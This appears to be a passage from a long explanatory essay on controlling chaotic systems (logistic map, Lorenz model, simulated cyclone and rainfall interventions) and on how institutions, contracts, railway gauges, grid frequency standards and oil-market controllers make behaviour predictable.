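They kept the ribbon repeating the same swing for more than 200,000 periods, or about 64 hours, with corrections of at most 9 per cent. An observer who knew that the controller would keep running could have forecast the ribbon's position days ahead. The computer calculated each correction in about a thousandth of a period, so the ribbon hardly moved between measurement and response.

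Experimenters later controlled chaos in electronic circuits, lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. But Boccaletti and colleagues wrote in 2000 that how to control patterns that extend across space, such as turbulence, was still an open question.

### How much the controller has to measure

Each step of the map at r = 3.9 multiplies the range of possible deviations by 1.9. To stop the range from growing, the measurements have to cut it by the same factor. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at most halve the range, so feedback has to carry an average of at least log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93, bits per step. Engineers call the general result the data-rate theorem.

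*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* shows that controlling a chaotic system requires a measurement channel whose capacity, in bits per use, is at least the rate at which errors grow. A controller with no measurements only disturbs the system further. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) analyzes this minimum using entropy, which describes how quickly a chaotic system produces new uncertainty.

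One bit per step is just enough to control the map. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width W around the fixed point. With one bit, it learns which half x is in. It then chooses r so that the middle of that half lands on the fixed point. The map stretches the half to a width of 0.95W, so without shocks the interval shrinks by 5 per cent at each step.

If a random shock of up to s in either direction also hits x at every step, the interval settles at a width of 40s with one bit per step. With two bits it settles at 3.8s, so the controller can tolerate shocks about ten times as large for the same width. With less than 0.93 bits per step, the interval keeps growing whatever the controller does. At r = 2.8 the interval shrinks without control, so the minimum is zero bits.

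The information also has to arrive in time. *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems* examines corrections based on the previous step's reading. The unmodified method then fails if deviations at least double each step. In the example they grow by a factor of 1.9, just under that limit, but even the best correction removes only about 5 per cent of the deviation per step, compared with nearly all of it when readings are current. With readings two steps old, the limit falls to 1.5, so the unmodified method fails on this map.

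A better controller can forecast the current x from an old reading and the corrections it has made since. But the measurement error grows by a factor of 1.9 with each step of delay, so this works only if the delay is well within the prediction horizon.

### Keeping Lorenz's butterfly in one wing

Holding a system at a single value is a very strict goal. An agent may only want to keep the system in one of two regimes. Lorenz's simplified model of convection, from 1963, is the standard test. It has three variables:

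dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A graph of the Lorenz system's motion resembles a butterfly. The state circles in one wing, where x is positive, or the other, where x is negative, and switches between them at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the state in one wing.

A control simulation experiment uses one simulation to stand in for nature. The controller cannot see that simulation's true state and must work from imperfect observations, as it would in reality. One orbit (a circuit of one wing) takes about 75 time steps, and Miyoshi and Sun's controller repeated the following procedure every eight steps.

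1. It observed all three variables, each with a typical error of 1.4, and combined the readings with its previous forecasts to produce three estimates of the current state. The estimates had a typical error of 0.32.
2. It ran a forecast from each estimate for four orbits.
3. If every forecast stayed in the chosen wing, it did nothing.
4. If any forecast crossed over, it compared one that crossed with one that stayed. The difference between them gave the direction in which to push nature, and it made a small push at each of the next seven steps.

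Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs for each size of push. They counted a run as successful only if the state stayed in one wing for all 8,000 steps, or about 107 orbits. The results below are for runs with four-orbit forecasts and pushes to all three variables.

| Size of each push | As a share of the observation error | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 39 |
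| 0.04 | 2.8% | 37 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 33 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 29 |
| 0.4 | 28% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 21 |

Pushes of about 3 per cent of the observation error were therefore enough. They evidently worked by accumulating, since many individual rounds of pushing failed to prevent a predicted crossing, yet control became much less reliable when Miyoshi and Sun left those rounds out. This may explain how pushes of 0.05 worked when the error about the current state was 0.32, even though an agent can't predict the effect of a push smaller than that error. Seven pushes in the same direction add up to 0.35, and the controller could push again after the next observation. Pushes in random directions were ineffective.

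Larger pushes did harm because the controller often acted on false alarms. A small push made little difference to a state that would have stayed in the wing anyway. But pushes of 0.4 or 0.5 were about as large as the distance the state moved in one step, so an unnecessary push could disturb it. In a version of the experiment where the controller knew the true future and pushed only when the push would work, large pushes were much more successful.

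Forecast length mattered too. Very few runs succeeded with forecasts shorter than about 2.5 orbits. Miyoshi and Sun point out that the average transition time between wings is about 2.3 orbits, so a shorter forecast often gives no warning of a transition.

Control made it possible to predict which wing the state would be in 100 orbits later, which nobody can do without it. At the best settings, the state was still in the chosen wing in 39 of 40 runs. This coarse forecast doesn't require knowing where in the wing the state will be or which pushes the controller will make. The controlled state also moved more slowly, about 0.58 per step compared with 0.96 without control, which suggests that the pushes kept it in calmer parts of the wing.

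Better observations didn't always bring better control. When the controller could observe only x, the typical error in its estimates nearly tripled to 0.91, yet all 40 runs succeeded with pushes from 0.03 to 0.1. This was probably because its three estimates were further apart, which made it more likely that at least one would predict an upcoming crossing. A more sophisticated controller shouldn't have to depend on this accidental effect.

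Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, developed a method that uses all the forecasts to work out the smallest push likely to achieve the goal. With suitable settings, it kept the same model in one wing for 128,000 steps, apart from a short start-up period that he didn't score. It also needed smaller pushes than the earlier method when both used forecasts of the same length.

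This method also worked with shorter forecasts, so the minimum of about 2.5 orbits comes from Miyoshi and Sun's method, not from the Lorenz model. But shorter forecasts required larger pushes, because each push had less time to grow. A controller can therefore trade forecast length against push size to some extent. This method can also make matters worse. One combination of a long forecast and a strong preference for meeting the goal sometimes drove the state out of the butterfly.

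In all these tests the controller had the system's exact equations, which never changed. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, made the task more realistic by adding a seasonal cycle and random noise to another of Lorenz's three-variable models. Their controller intervened either when small errors were about to grow quickly or when a statistical model gave a high probability of entering a dangerous regime. The two warnings tended to coincide, which is useful because the statistical one relies on patterns in past observations, not the equations.

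### The duality principle

Miyoshi's duality principle, which treats control as forecasting in reverse, comes from the mathematics of synchronisation. Let u be the state of a chaotic system that leads and v the state of an identical system that follows. The leader obeys du/dt = f(u), and the follower obeys

dv/dt = f(v) + K(u − v),

where K sets how strongly the follower responds to the gap between them. In forecasting, the computer model is the follower. In control, the atmosphere is, and a chosen simulation leads.

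With only one variable, a small gap e changes as de/dt = (λ − K)e, so the follower catches up if K is greater than the error growth rate λ. With λ at 0.35 per day, as in the earlier weather example, setting K to 0.5 would halve the gap about every four and a half days. The force is K times the gap, so it shrinks with the gap.

Nobody can tell in advance which tiny push would prevent a storm. *A duality principle for chaotic systems* proposes making repeated corrections instead, so that the controller only has to keep the atmosphere close to its target from one correction to the next. The available interventions must be able to reach that target.

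RIKEN expects the framework to help in studying interventions in systems "from ecosystems to economics", but for now that is an ambition. The method needs a simulation realistic enough to serve as a target, and economists have nothing comparable to a weather model.

### From three variables to a cyclone

Sawada and colleagues weakened a simulated cyclone with hourly interventions by applying Sawada's method to a model with about eight million grid boxes. One of 101 simulations stood in for the real storm, and the controller drew its estimates from the other hundred. It compared those hundred forecasts to find where drier air near the sea was associated with a weaker storm an hour later, and removed water vapour where that association was strongest relative to its uncertainty.

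The controller tried to raise the pressure at the storm's centre modestly, from about 955 hectopascals to 960, which would weaken the storm. The loosest of the six settings let it treat the whole area within 500 kilometres of the eye. The strictest, the one that failed, limited it to places where the signal was at least 95 per cent as strong as at the best place. A threshold of 92.5 per cent still worked, although the storm took longer to respond.

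Even if each intervention covered only 1,000 square kilometres, the controller would have to remove about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, or roughly 300,000 tonnes of water each time. Sawada and colleagues mention reports that chemical films can reduce evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, enough for the 25 to 50 per cent cut the controller needed. But nobody knows how well such films would work on the open ocean or how they would affect marine life.

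The simulated observations were far better than any available over a real ocean. They covered wind, humidity and temperature at about a million points every hour, with temperatures accurate to a tenth of a degree. The controller used the same weather model that produced the storm, so its forecasts had no errors from faulty physics. Sawada and colleagues made only one run at each setting, so they can't say how often the method would succeed.

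It is also hard to tell whether an intervention in a real storm has worked, as Project Stormfury's inconclusive record shows. The project followed a trial in September 1961, when an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther. Observations from a second aircraft then showed that the winds near the eye had lost energy. But hurricanes also weaken on their own. To credit the seeding, the researchers needed to know what Esther would have done without it, and no forecast was accurate enough to establish that. In a simulation, anyone can run the same storm again without the intervention.

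### Errors that flow in from outside

The simulated cyclone formed over a uniform ocean with no other weather systems nearby, but a real storm is part of a global atmosphere. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (Sawada, 2026) argues that this is a serious problem for the duality principle. Weather centres keep a model close to the real atmosphere by adjusting the model's variables all over the world, and nobody can adjust the real atmosphere that widely. Sawada writes that the duality, taken strictly, implies that weather control is impossible.

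He proposes a more limited goal, which is to keep one region close to its target for a limited time. Suppose the controller reduces the error inside the region at a rate γ, while the error outside grows at the usual rate λ and leaks in at a rate b. The time before the inside error exceeds its starting size is then approximately

T = (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)E_in/(bE_out)],

where E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the target and the real weather inside and outside the region. The formula assumes that γ is large enough for the controller to remove the initial inside error quickly.

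For example, if errors outside double every two days, γ is 2 per day, b is 0.5 per day and the two initial differences are equal, control lasts about four and a half days. Doubling γ extends that to a little over six days, and halving the leakage b extends it to six and a half. The duration has the same logarithmic form as the horizon formula, so stronger control of one region has the same diminishing returns as better measurement.

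Sawada tested the idea on an equation that produces shifting chaotic patterns across a square. When he placed sufficiently strong controls throughout the square, the whole pattern followed its target. He then placed the same controls only in a small box covering about 1/256 of the area. The pattern in the box followed the target briefly, until errors from outside disrupted it. How long the match lasted varied greatly among 100 pairs of starting patterns, even with identical controls.

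The choice of target therefore matters as much as the strength of the controls. A good target differs from the natural weather only inside the region, so that few errors flow in. The target also has to change often, because no region's weather can follow one target for long. A government that wanted a dry summer for its capital would have to choose a new target every few days and keep intervening until autumn.

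AI can make the search for interventions much faster. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* used Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast to design small changes in wind and temperature for 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022. Each design took 8.4 seconds. In the forecasts shown in detail, rain decreased in the target area and increased in neighbouring areas, where people might object.

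The comparison method in the same study shows the risk of relying on a model. It searched more directly for changes that would reduce the forecast rain and removed nearly all of that rain from the target area, in some cases without adding any nearby. Real weather doesn't behave like that. The search had found flaws in GenCast. AI weather models also reproduce the growth of very small errors badly, so they can't reliably predict the effect of a very small push. Nobody has tried any of these designs on real weather.

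### Systems with many unstable directions

Errors can grow in a great many directions in the atmosphere, compared with only one in the logistic map. A controller therefore can't wait for the atmosphere to come close to the target by chance. If ten quantities varied independently and each spent 1 per cent of the time near its target, all ten would be near their targets together only once in 10²⁰ steps. The controller has to steer the system, which requires a good forecasting model.

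An agent also needs a way to push against every unstable direction that matters to its goal. Boccaletti and colleagues show that it can lack one even in two dimensions. A system may approach a fixed point along one direction and leave it along another. If changing the setting moves the fixed point only along the direction of approach, small changes can't stop the system from leaving. Even an agent with perfect measurements and unlimited intelligence could then need a different control.

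Getting enough information may be less of an obstacle than applying enough force. Under the data-rate theorem, the minimum information needed to control a system is the sum of the bits required for each unstable direction. If the weather had a million such directions and errors doubled daily in each, the minimum would be a million bits a day, or about 125 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. The real atmosphere would need far more, because errors in individual clouds double much faster and no instrument collects only the bits needed for control. But satellites already send back enormous amounts of data, whereas nobody has a practical way to remove 300,000 tonnes of vapour from the air over a patch of ocean within an hour.

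A more capable agent could use less force by calculating more precisely where and when to push. The controller in the cyclone simulation did this by choosing new places every hour, but the treatment was no easier to carry out.

Redesigning a system can remove its unstable directions, so that nobody has to measure or counteract them. Engineers have long preferred this approach for machines. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, the usual ways to stop irregular fluctuations include adding damping and moving the machine to a safer operating point.

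## How institutions and shared standards make behaviour predictable

A driver in Britain can predict that the next thousand cars coming the other way will keep left, without knowing anything about the people in them. Nobody has to monitor or correct those drivers. Each keeps left because the others do, and would soon crash otherwise. The rule works much like redesigning a machine to remove an unstable direction, although it applies to people who have their own plans.

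The economist Ludwig Lachmann thought that human action was more volatile than nature, and therefore a greater danger to people's plans. He described institutions as common signposts that let many people coordinate. *Coherence and Flexibility* (Langlois, 1986) expresses this idea using entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose two people each choose one of three actions, and each gains 3 if the choices match and nothing if they don't. If both choose at random, all nine combinations are equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits per round, and each person gains 1 on average. Once both settle on the same action, the entropy is zero and each gains 3 every round.

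### Why limited agents follow rules

Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), argued that people who always picked the best action, as economists usually assume they do, would be extremely hard to predict, because they would respond to every small change around them. Real people misread situations and choose badly, so they often do better by following a rule, which also makes their behaviour easy for others to predict. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes the cause as a gap between an agent's competence and the difficulty of its problem. When the gap is large, simple rules generally work better over time than attempts to find the best action.

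Heiner's condition tells an agent whether to keep an action available for case-by-case use or to rule it out altogether. Let p be the chance that the moment is right for the action, h the chance that the agent takes it when the moment is right, and f the chance that the agent takes it when the moment is wrong. The gain from a correct use is g, and the loss from a mistaken one is l. The action is worth keeping if phg is greater than (1 − p)fl, which means

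h/f > [(1 − p)/p] × (l/g).

The left side is how reliably the agent uses the action, and the right side is how reliable it needs to be.

For example, an investor might sell all her shares whenever a crash seems near. Suppose a crash comes in one month out of 50, selling beforehand saves 20 per cent of her money, and selling in any other month costs her 1 per cent. Selling is worthwhile only if she is more than 2.45 times (49 × 1/20) as likely to sell before a crash as in any other month. If she sells before 30 per cent of crashes and in 10 per cent of other months, her ratio is 3 and she gains on average. If she sells in 20 per cent of other months, the ratio is only 1.5, and she would do better never to sell. With a crash in one month out of ten, the required ratio would fall to 0.45, and even selling at random would pay. Because rarer events require a higher ratio, people who follow rules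 give up some responses that would help in unusual conditions.

In a later paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois pointed out that people also behave predictably when their surroundings hardly change, because the same action keeps working. The table applies their model to an environment with two states. A specialised action gains 3 if it matches the state and nothing otherwise, while a general-purpose action always gains 2.

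| Surroundings | Chance of the commoner state | Chance of reading the state correctly | Always take one specialised action | Respond case by case | Always take the general action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 95% | 90% | 2.85 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Changeable | 70% | 80% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Very volatile | 50% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The agent follows a rule in calm surroundings, responds case by case in changeable ones, and returns to a rule in very volatile ones. The rule for calm surroundings is more productive than the rule for very volatile ones. A farmer who can rely on buying bread can grow only cotton, but one who can't should grow some wheat. Institutions let people specialise by making other people's behaviour steadier.

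Heiner's argument implies that a much more capable agent would be harder for others to predict, because it would meet his condition for a wider range of actions and so need fewer rules. It could still easily predict neighbours who follow rules. The argument doesn't apply to rules meant to match what others do, such as keeping left on the road, which even a perfect driver would follow.

### A promise that lasts twenty years

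The economic historian Douglass North argued in a 1990 book that people create institutions to reduce uncertainty in exchange. *Institutions* (North, 1991) defines them to include both formal rules, such as laws, and informal ones, such as customs. Cooperation is easy to sustain among a few people who deal with one another repeatedly and know one another's record, but much harder between strangers who may never meet again. Long-distance merchants first sent relatives with the cargo and paid for armed guards or protection on the way. Later they relied on notaries and merchant courts. As trade grew more complex and impersonal, family ties and the threat of being shunned were no longer enough, and traders needed courts that would enforce contracts between strangers.

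Suppose there is no court to enforce a contract between a coal mine and its only possible customer, the power station next door. The mine would cost £300 million to open and £25 a tonne to run, and the station would take a million tonnes a year. The station promises £50 a tonne, but once the mine is open, the station could cut its offer to £30. The owner would have to accept, because £30 still covers the running cost, but a surplus of £5 million a year would take 60 years to repay the investment. An owner who foresees this won't open the mine.

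A 20-year contract at £50 solves the problem if both sides expect a court to enforce it. The owner can forecast a surplus of £25 million a year, enough to repay the £300 million in 12 years, ignoring interest. The station can forecast its coal bill for two decades. Neither can forecast the market price of coal any better than before, but that price no longer affects what the station pays the owner.

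Suppose the station can buy coal elsewhere for £35 after ten years. Breaking the contract would then save it £150 million over the remaining decade. If the mine has a 90 per cent chance of winning £150 million in damages, and the case would cost the station £20 million to fight, a breach costs £155 million on average and the station keeps paying. If courts enforce such contracts only half the time, a breach costs £95 million on average, which is less than it saves, so the mine can't rely much on the station's promise.

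Events outside the contract also affect how far ahead the parties can rely on it. If bankruptcy or a change in the law has a 1 per cent chance of ending the contract each year, the contract has an 82 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent, that chance falls to 36 per cent.

Fixed-price contracts are most tempting to break when market prices move furthest, because a breach then saves the most money. In 1975 the American company Westinghouse told more than twenty power companies that it wouldn't deliver tens of millions of pounds of uranium it had promised at fixed prices, after the market price had risen far above them. A federal judge rejected its excuse in 1978, and most of the buyers settled. They had signed the contracts to protect themselves from such a price rise, but they still spent years in litigation.

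Enforcement is expensive even when it works. The World Bank estimated in 2019 that suing over an unpaid commercial bill in a rich country took about 590 days and cost about 21 per cent of the claim, though it later ended the series because of irregularities in some countries' data. Most contracts never reach court, so the average cost per contract is far lower. But societies also spend money outside the courts to make exchange dependable. North cites an estimate that transactions, including finance, insurance and the coordination of business, accounted for 25 per cent of American national product in 1870 and 45 per cent in 1970. Much of that growth came from greater specialisation, so not all of it is a cost of enforcing promises.

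The ruler has to be predictable too. North argues that a capital market won't develop where a ruler can seize assets at will, and that England solved this by making parliament supreme over the crown after 1688. The English government paid 14 per cent on a long-term loan in 1693 and could borrow at about 3 per cent by the late 1730s. Rates stayed high and erratic for much of that time, which suggests that lenders took decades to trust the new arrangement, though wars also kept rates up.

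Courts make their own decisions easier to predict by following precedent. This is difficult because, as Callander and Clark (2017) describe in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, judges have to work out the facts of a dispute, find the right principle, and state it through a single case clearly enough to guide later courts. A predictable rule can also be a bad one. *The Evolution of Precedent* models judges who have personal biases and find it burdensome to change precedent. It finds that the law reaches efficient rules only in very special circumstances, although it improves on average under more plausible ones.

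People disagree about how much of this anyone planned. Lachmann thought institutions were successful plans that had spread by imitation. North (2005) calls institutional change a deliberate process, in which people try to reduce the uncertainty their organisations face. Both can be right about the common law, since each judge means to settle a case but nobody designed the whole. The difference between planned and unplanned institutions matters to an agent that wants to make its surroundings predictable, because it can write a contract but can't create a body of precedent that took three centuries to build up.

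### Thirteen thousand miles of track

Railways in the American South planned a change of gauge and carried it out in two days. Until 1886 most of them ran on rails five feet apart, while nearly all railways elsewhere in the country used 4 feet 8½ inches. In the 1850s, each break in gauge delayed through freight by a day while workers moved it between trains by hand. Later, steam hoists could lift a car so that its wheels could be swapped, but trains still had to queue, and the mismatched cars ran slowly and were liable to tip on curves.

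From 31 May to 1 June 1886, work gangs moved one rail three inches inwards on 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge, 4 feet 9 inches, was close enough to the national standard for trains to run straight through.

Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, explains why the companies had to convert together. If a railway at the border converted alone, the break in gauge would only move to the far end of its line, and if a railway further south did so, it would create a second break. The companies could therefore all prefer a common gauge and still not convert.

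The railways could agree on a date to convert because they already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association. The cartel also prevented price competition, so they could expect to recover the cost of converting, which Gross puts at $1.2 million or more. One railway spent about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had been costing it directly each year. In Gross's model, competing railways would never convert together, because competition would pass all the savings on to customers. He allows that the real ones might have converted eventually, and two lines from the Midwest had already done so on their own.

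Gross measured the effects by comparing rail and steamship freight on 52 routes from northern ports, since ships had always avoided the breaks. The railways' average share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent on the shorter routes. It did not change significantly on the longer ones, where a fixed delay at the border mattered less. Total freight grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and the cartel's rates hardly changed in the following year. Investors seem to have expected the railways to keep most of the gain. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than would be expected from the market's movements.

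A shipper in Baltimore could now expect a loaded car to reach Atlanta without waiting for new wheels, and a car builder could expect the same wheels to fit for decades. Gross measured traffic, not punctuality, so the shift from ships to rail is only indirect evidence that journeys became more predictable. Faster service would also have attracted freight.

The cartel's members could predict the future of the gauge far better than their own. Congress banned their system for sharing traffic within nine months, and the cartel had dissolved by 1897. Trains in the South still run on the standard gauge about 140 years after the conversion.

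### Fifty cycles a second

An electricity grid needs continual correction, unlike rails, which stay where workers put them. Generators across continental Europe turn in step, so the mains frequency is practically the same in Lisbon and Warsaw. The target is 50 cycles a second (hertz). The frequency falls when people draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less.

European rules set a normal range of 49.95 to 50.05 hertz for the frequency of the electricity grid, and allow no more than 15,000 minutes outside it per year. If grid operators meet that limit, anyone can forecast the frequency at a random minute next year to within 0.1 per cent, with at least a 97 per cent chance of being right. Nobody can forecast the demand for power in that minute nearly as accurately, or predict which power stations will have broken down.

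The operators keep 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve, roughly the output of two of the largest generating units. It responds automatically in proportion to how far the frequency is from its 50-hertz target, and reaches full output within 30 seconds if the gap is 0.2 hertz. Each hundredth of a hertz therefore activates 150 megawatts. If a 1,000-megawatt power station fails, the frequency should settle no more than about 0.07 hertz below target. Slower reserves then return it to 50 hertz and free the fast reserve for the next failure.

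Continental Europe's engineered power grid also depends on each country doing its share. In early 2018, Kosovo was using more power than it generated, and Serbia, which was responsible for balancing the area, didn't make up the difference because of a political dispute, not a technical fault. From mid-January to early March, the grid's frequency averaged 49.996 hertz instead of 50. The error was less than one part in ten thousand, but clocks that keep time by counting mains cycles fell almost six minutes behind across the continent. The operators needed a political agreement to end the deviation.

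The reserves also protect only against the kind of shock their designers planned for. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after a cascade that began with excess voltage, which frequency reserves can't prevent.

### Steady rules and an open future

Anyone who knows that sockets will supply 50 hertz can invent an appliance and sell it across a continent. The standard makes the power supply predictable, but it also makes it harder to predict which appliances people will use. Heiner argued similarly that predictable behaviour in the smaller parts of an organisation allows more complex behaviour in the whole. Secure property rights work the same way. They let investors pay for factories and research that take decades to earn a return, and some of that research produces things nobody expected. In 1900, an English lawyer could have predicted how a court would treat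 unpaid debts in 1930 much better than an engineer could have predicted that some of those debts would be for radios.

Behaviour can also be hard to predict where institutions barely change. North describes the suq, a kind of bazaar found in North Africa and the Middle East for thousands of years. Traders haggle over every term, weights and measures are only partly standardised, and people make money by knowing more than the other side. A buyer can't predict what the next bargain will cost, but an observer could have predicted with some confidence that the bazaar would work in much the same way a century later. North argues that the suq has changed so little because the skills that make money there don't lead anyone to build better institutions.

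Few societies would make that sacrifice for that kind of foresight. In his later work, North argued that economic change depends on "adaptive efficiency", a society's ability to create institutions that are stable but flexible. By that standard, a good legal order is hard to predict a century ahead, even if court rulings are easy to predict a year ahead.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He supported the second premise by arguing that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, someone who could state on Monday the theory she will discover on Friday would have discovered it on Monday.

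This limit differs from chaos, where forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow. A forecaster in 1900 couldn't foresee nuclear reactors because nobody had thought of them yet. Better instruments don't extend the forecasting horizon much in such cases, although slower discovery would.

Popper's argument is narrower than its conclusion suggests. It applies only to the content of a discovery, and people can sometimes predict progress without knowing how it will happen. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and he was roughly right, though he couldn't have described the inventions involved. The argument also applies only to a predictor's own discoveries. A chemist who has already found a reaction can predict that her competitors will find it soon, so an agent well ahead of everyone else might foresee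 much of what others will learn, but not its own next idea.

Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain conditions will lead to certain results. An essay in Mises Wire notes that Marx's defenders use a similar distinction when they say he described tendencies, not an inevitable future. Many things also depend little on new knowledge. Someone who predicted in 1890 that southern trains would still use the standard gauge in 1990 would have been right, despite the car, the aeroplane and the computer. The same person would probably have been wrong about how much railways would matter by then.

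An agent could try to escape Popper's limit by discouraging discovery. North mentions research on tribal societies that treat innovation as a threat to the group's survival, and a government could discourage innovation deliberately. Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept the country largely at peace for more than two centuries, partly by tightly restricting foreign trade and travel. But their restrictions did not stop innovation abroad. In 1853 American warships, some of them steam-powered, arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, and the regime fell 15 years later.

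## Whether monopolies make their markets predictable

Shared rules and standards make a market steadier for everyone who trades in it. A firm large enough to set prices or dictate terms to its suppliers can also steady the market for its own benefit. Several economists have thought that large firms do this so that they have less to forecast.

### Firms that would rather not forecast

Richard Cyert and James March found in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that managers avoid long-range prediction where they can and deal with problems as they come up. Managers also arrange what Cyert and March called a negotiated environment of long contracts, industry customs and standard ways of setting prices. One department store priced its ordinary stock by dividing the cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. Using this rule, Cyert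 and March predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent. A rival store that knew the rule could have predicted most of the prices too.

John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that modern technology makes such control necessary. Ford sold its first car within months of its founding in 1903, but by the 1960s it had to spend about $59 million designing the Mustang and tooling up before anyone could buy one. Galbraith thought no firm would risk so much on whatever buyers wanted when the car was ready. A firm would instead buy up its suppliers, sign long contracts, or grow so large that others had to accept its terms, and it would advertise to create the demand it had planned for. He pointed out that none of the hundred largest American industrial companies lost money in 1957, a recession year.

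John Hicks had a less strenuous picture of monopoly, writing in a 1935 survey of the theory that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Suppose a monopolist with no running costs sells 100 − P units at a price of P. The best price is 50, which brings in 2,500, but a price of 40 or 60 brings in 2,400. Misjudging the price by a fifth therefore reduces profit by only 4 per cent. By contrast, a competitive firm with a profit margin of 3 per cent makes a loss if the market price is 4 per cent below its forecast. Hicks's monopolist doesn't need to see further ahead than a competitive firm, because its profits are less sensitive to mistakes.

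Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) found some evidence for the quiet life in American states that passed laws making hostile takeovers harder. Firms there closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones and became less productive. But the laws protected managers from takeovers, not from competitors, so this is only indirect evidence about monopoly.

Wiltbank and colleagues (2006) distinguished two choices that strategists often treat as one: how hard to try to predict the future and how hard to try to control it.

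| | Little emphasis on control | Strong emphasis on control |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong emphasis on prediction** | Planning: forecast the market and position the firm for it | Visionary: picture a future market and build it |
| **Little emphasis on prediction** | Adaptive: respond quickly to whatever happens | Transformative: find partners who will commit, and let the goal take shape with them |

Galbraith's large firm belongs in the visionary group because it still has to predict whether its advertising will sell the car. But control doesn't require a monopoly. In a later survey of 121 people who invest their own money in new companies, Wiltbank and colleagues found that those who emphasised control had fewer failures and no fewer big successes. The better investors may have preferred control, so the survey doesn't show that control caused the difference.

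### The price of oil under different controllers

The history of oil is an unusually long test of whether controlling a market makes it more predictable. Since drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859, a monopoly, a group of regulators and a cartel have each influenced its price, with freer periods in between. When no one controls it, the price swings widely because neither buyers nor drillers can respond quickly to a shortage.

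Suppose a 10 per cent rise in the price of oil cuts consumption by only about 1 per cent, and an accident removes 5 per cent of the supply. The price has to rise by about 67 per cent before consumption falls to match the supply. If a producer with idle wells replaces four-fifths of the missing oil, the price rises by only 11 per cent. This is feedback control, and the idle wells serve the same purpose as spare generators on an electricity grid.

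In *Welcome Back to Boom–Bust Oil Prices*, McNally (2015), an energy consultant who once advised President George W. Bush, credits the calm periods to controllers who held spare capacity of this kind. Phases' *Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime* gives figures for the early years from McNally's later book, *Crude Volatility*. Fitzgerald explains in a review that the book measures how much prices varied within each year. Dvir and Rogoff (2009) used yearly prices in *Three Epochs of Oil*, so the figures below are comparable only within a single source.

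| Period | Who could adjust supply | Price swings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1880s | Railways, to some extent | 53% a year on average | Phases |
| Mid-1880s to 1911 | Standard Oil | 24% a year on average | Phases |
| 1930–31 | Nobody effectively | Fell from $1.15 to $0.15 | Phases |
| 1935–72 | Texas and other state regulators, with the large oil companies | About two-thirds less volatile than in 1879–1934 | Dvir and Rogoff |
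| 1973–2008 | OPEC, with varying success | About as volatile as in 1879–1934 | Dvir and Rogoff |
| Most of the 1990s | OPEC | Generally stayed between $18 and $22 | McNally |
| July to December 2008 | Nobody effectively | Fell from $147 to $33 | McNally |

OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, has had mixed results in keeping the oil price steady. The price more than doubled in 1979–80, around the time of the Iranian revolution, but it was fairly steady for most of the 1990s, when OPEC held back output equal to about 5 per cent of world demand. McNally thinks OPEC began to lose control of the price after 2003. CME Group, which runs the main American oil futures market, reported that the price ranged from $119 to $81 on a single day in March 2026.

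John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled prices as the dominant buyer of crude oil. In January 1895 it told producers that it would stop paying the price set on the oil exchange and instead pay one "as high as the markets of the world will justify", according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *End of Oil Exchanges*. The exchanges soon closed. Brown and Partridge, in *The death of a market* (1998), ask why Standard would discard an efficient way of finding the price, and consider its buying power and the cost of trading on the exchange.

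Oil prices were calmest under the Texas Railroad Commission, the state agency that regulated oil. Prices had collapsed in 1930–31 because of a huge discovery in East Texas, and the governors of Texas and Oklahoma sent troops to shut down wells. By 1935 legal quotas had replaced the troops. Every month or two, refiners told the regulators how much oil they meant to buy. The regulators subtracted imports, oil from other states and the output of small exempt wells, then divided the rest among the remaining wells.

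Banks could now predict an oil producer's income better and began to lend against oil that was still in the ground. The quotas therefore seem to have helped other people plan further ahead. But Texas made its corrections by changing how much drillers could produce. It allowed them 76 per cent of the state's capacity in 1951 and only 27 per cent in the early 1960s, so they could forecast their price much better than their output.

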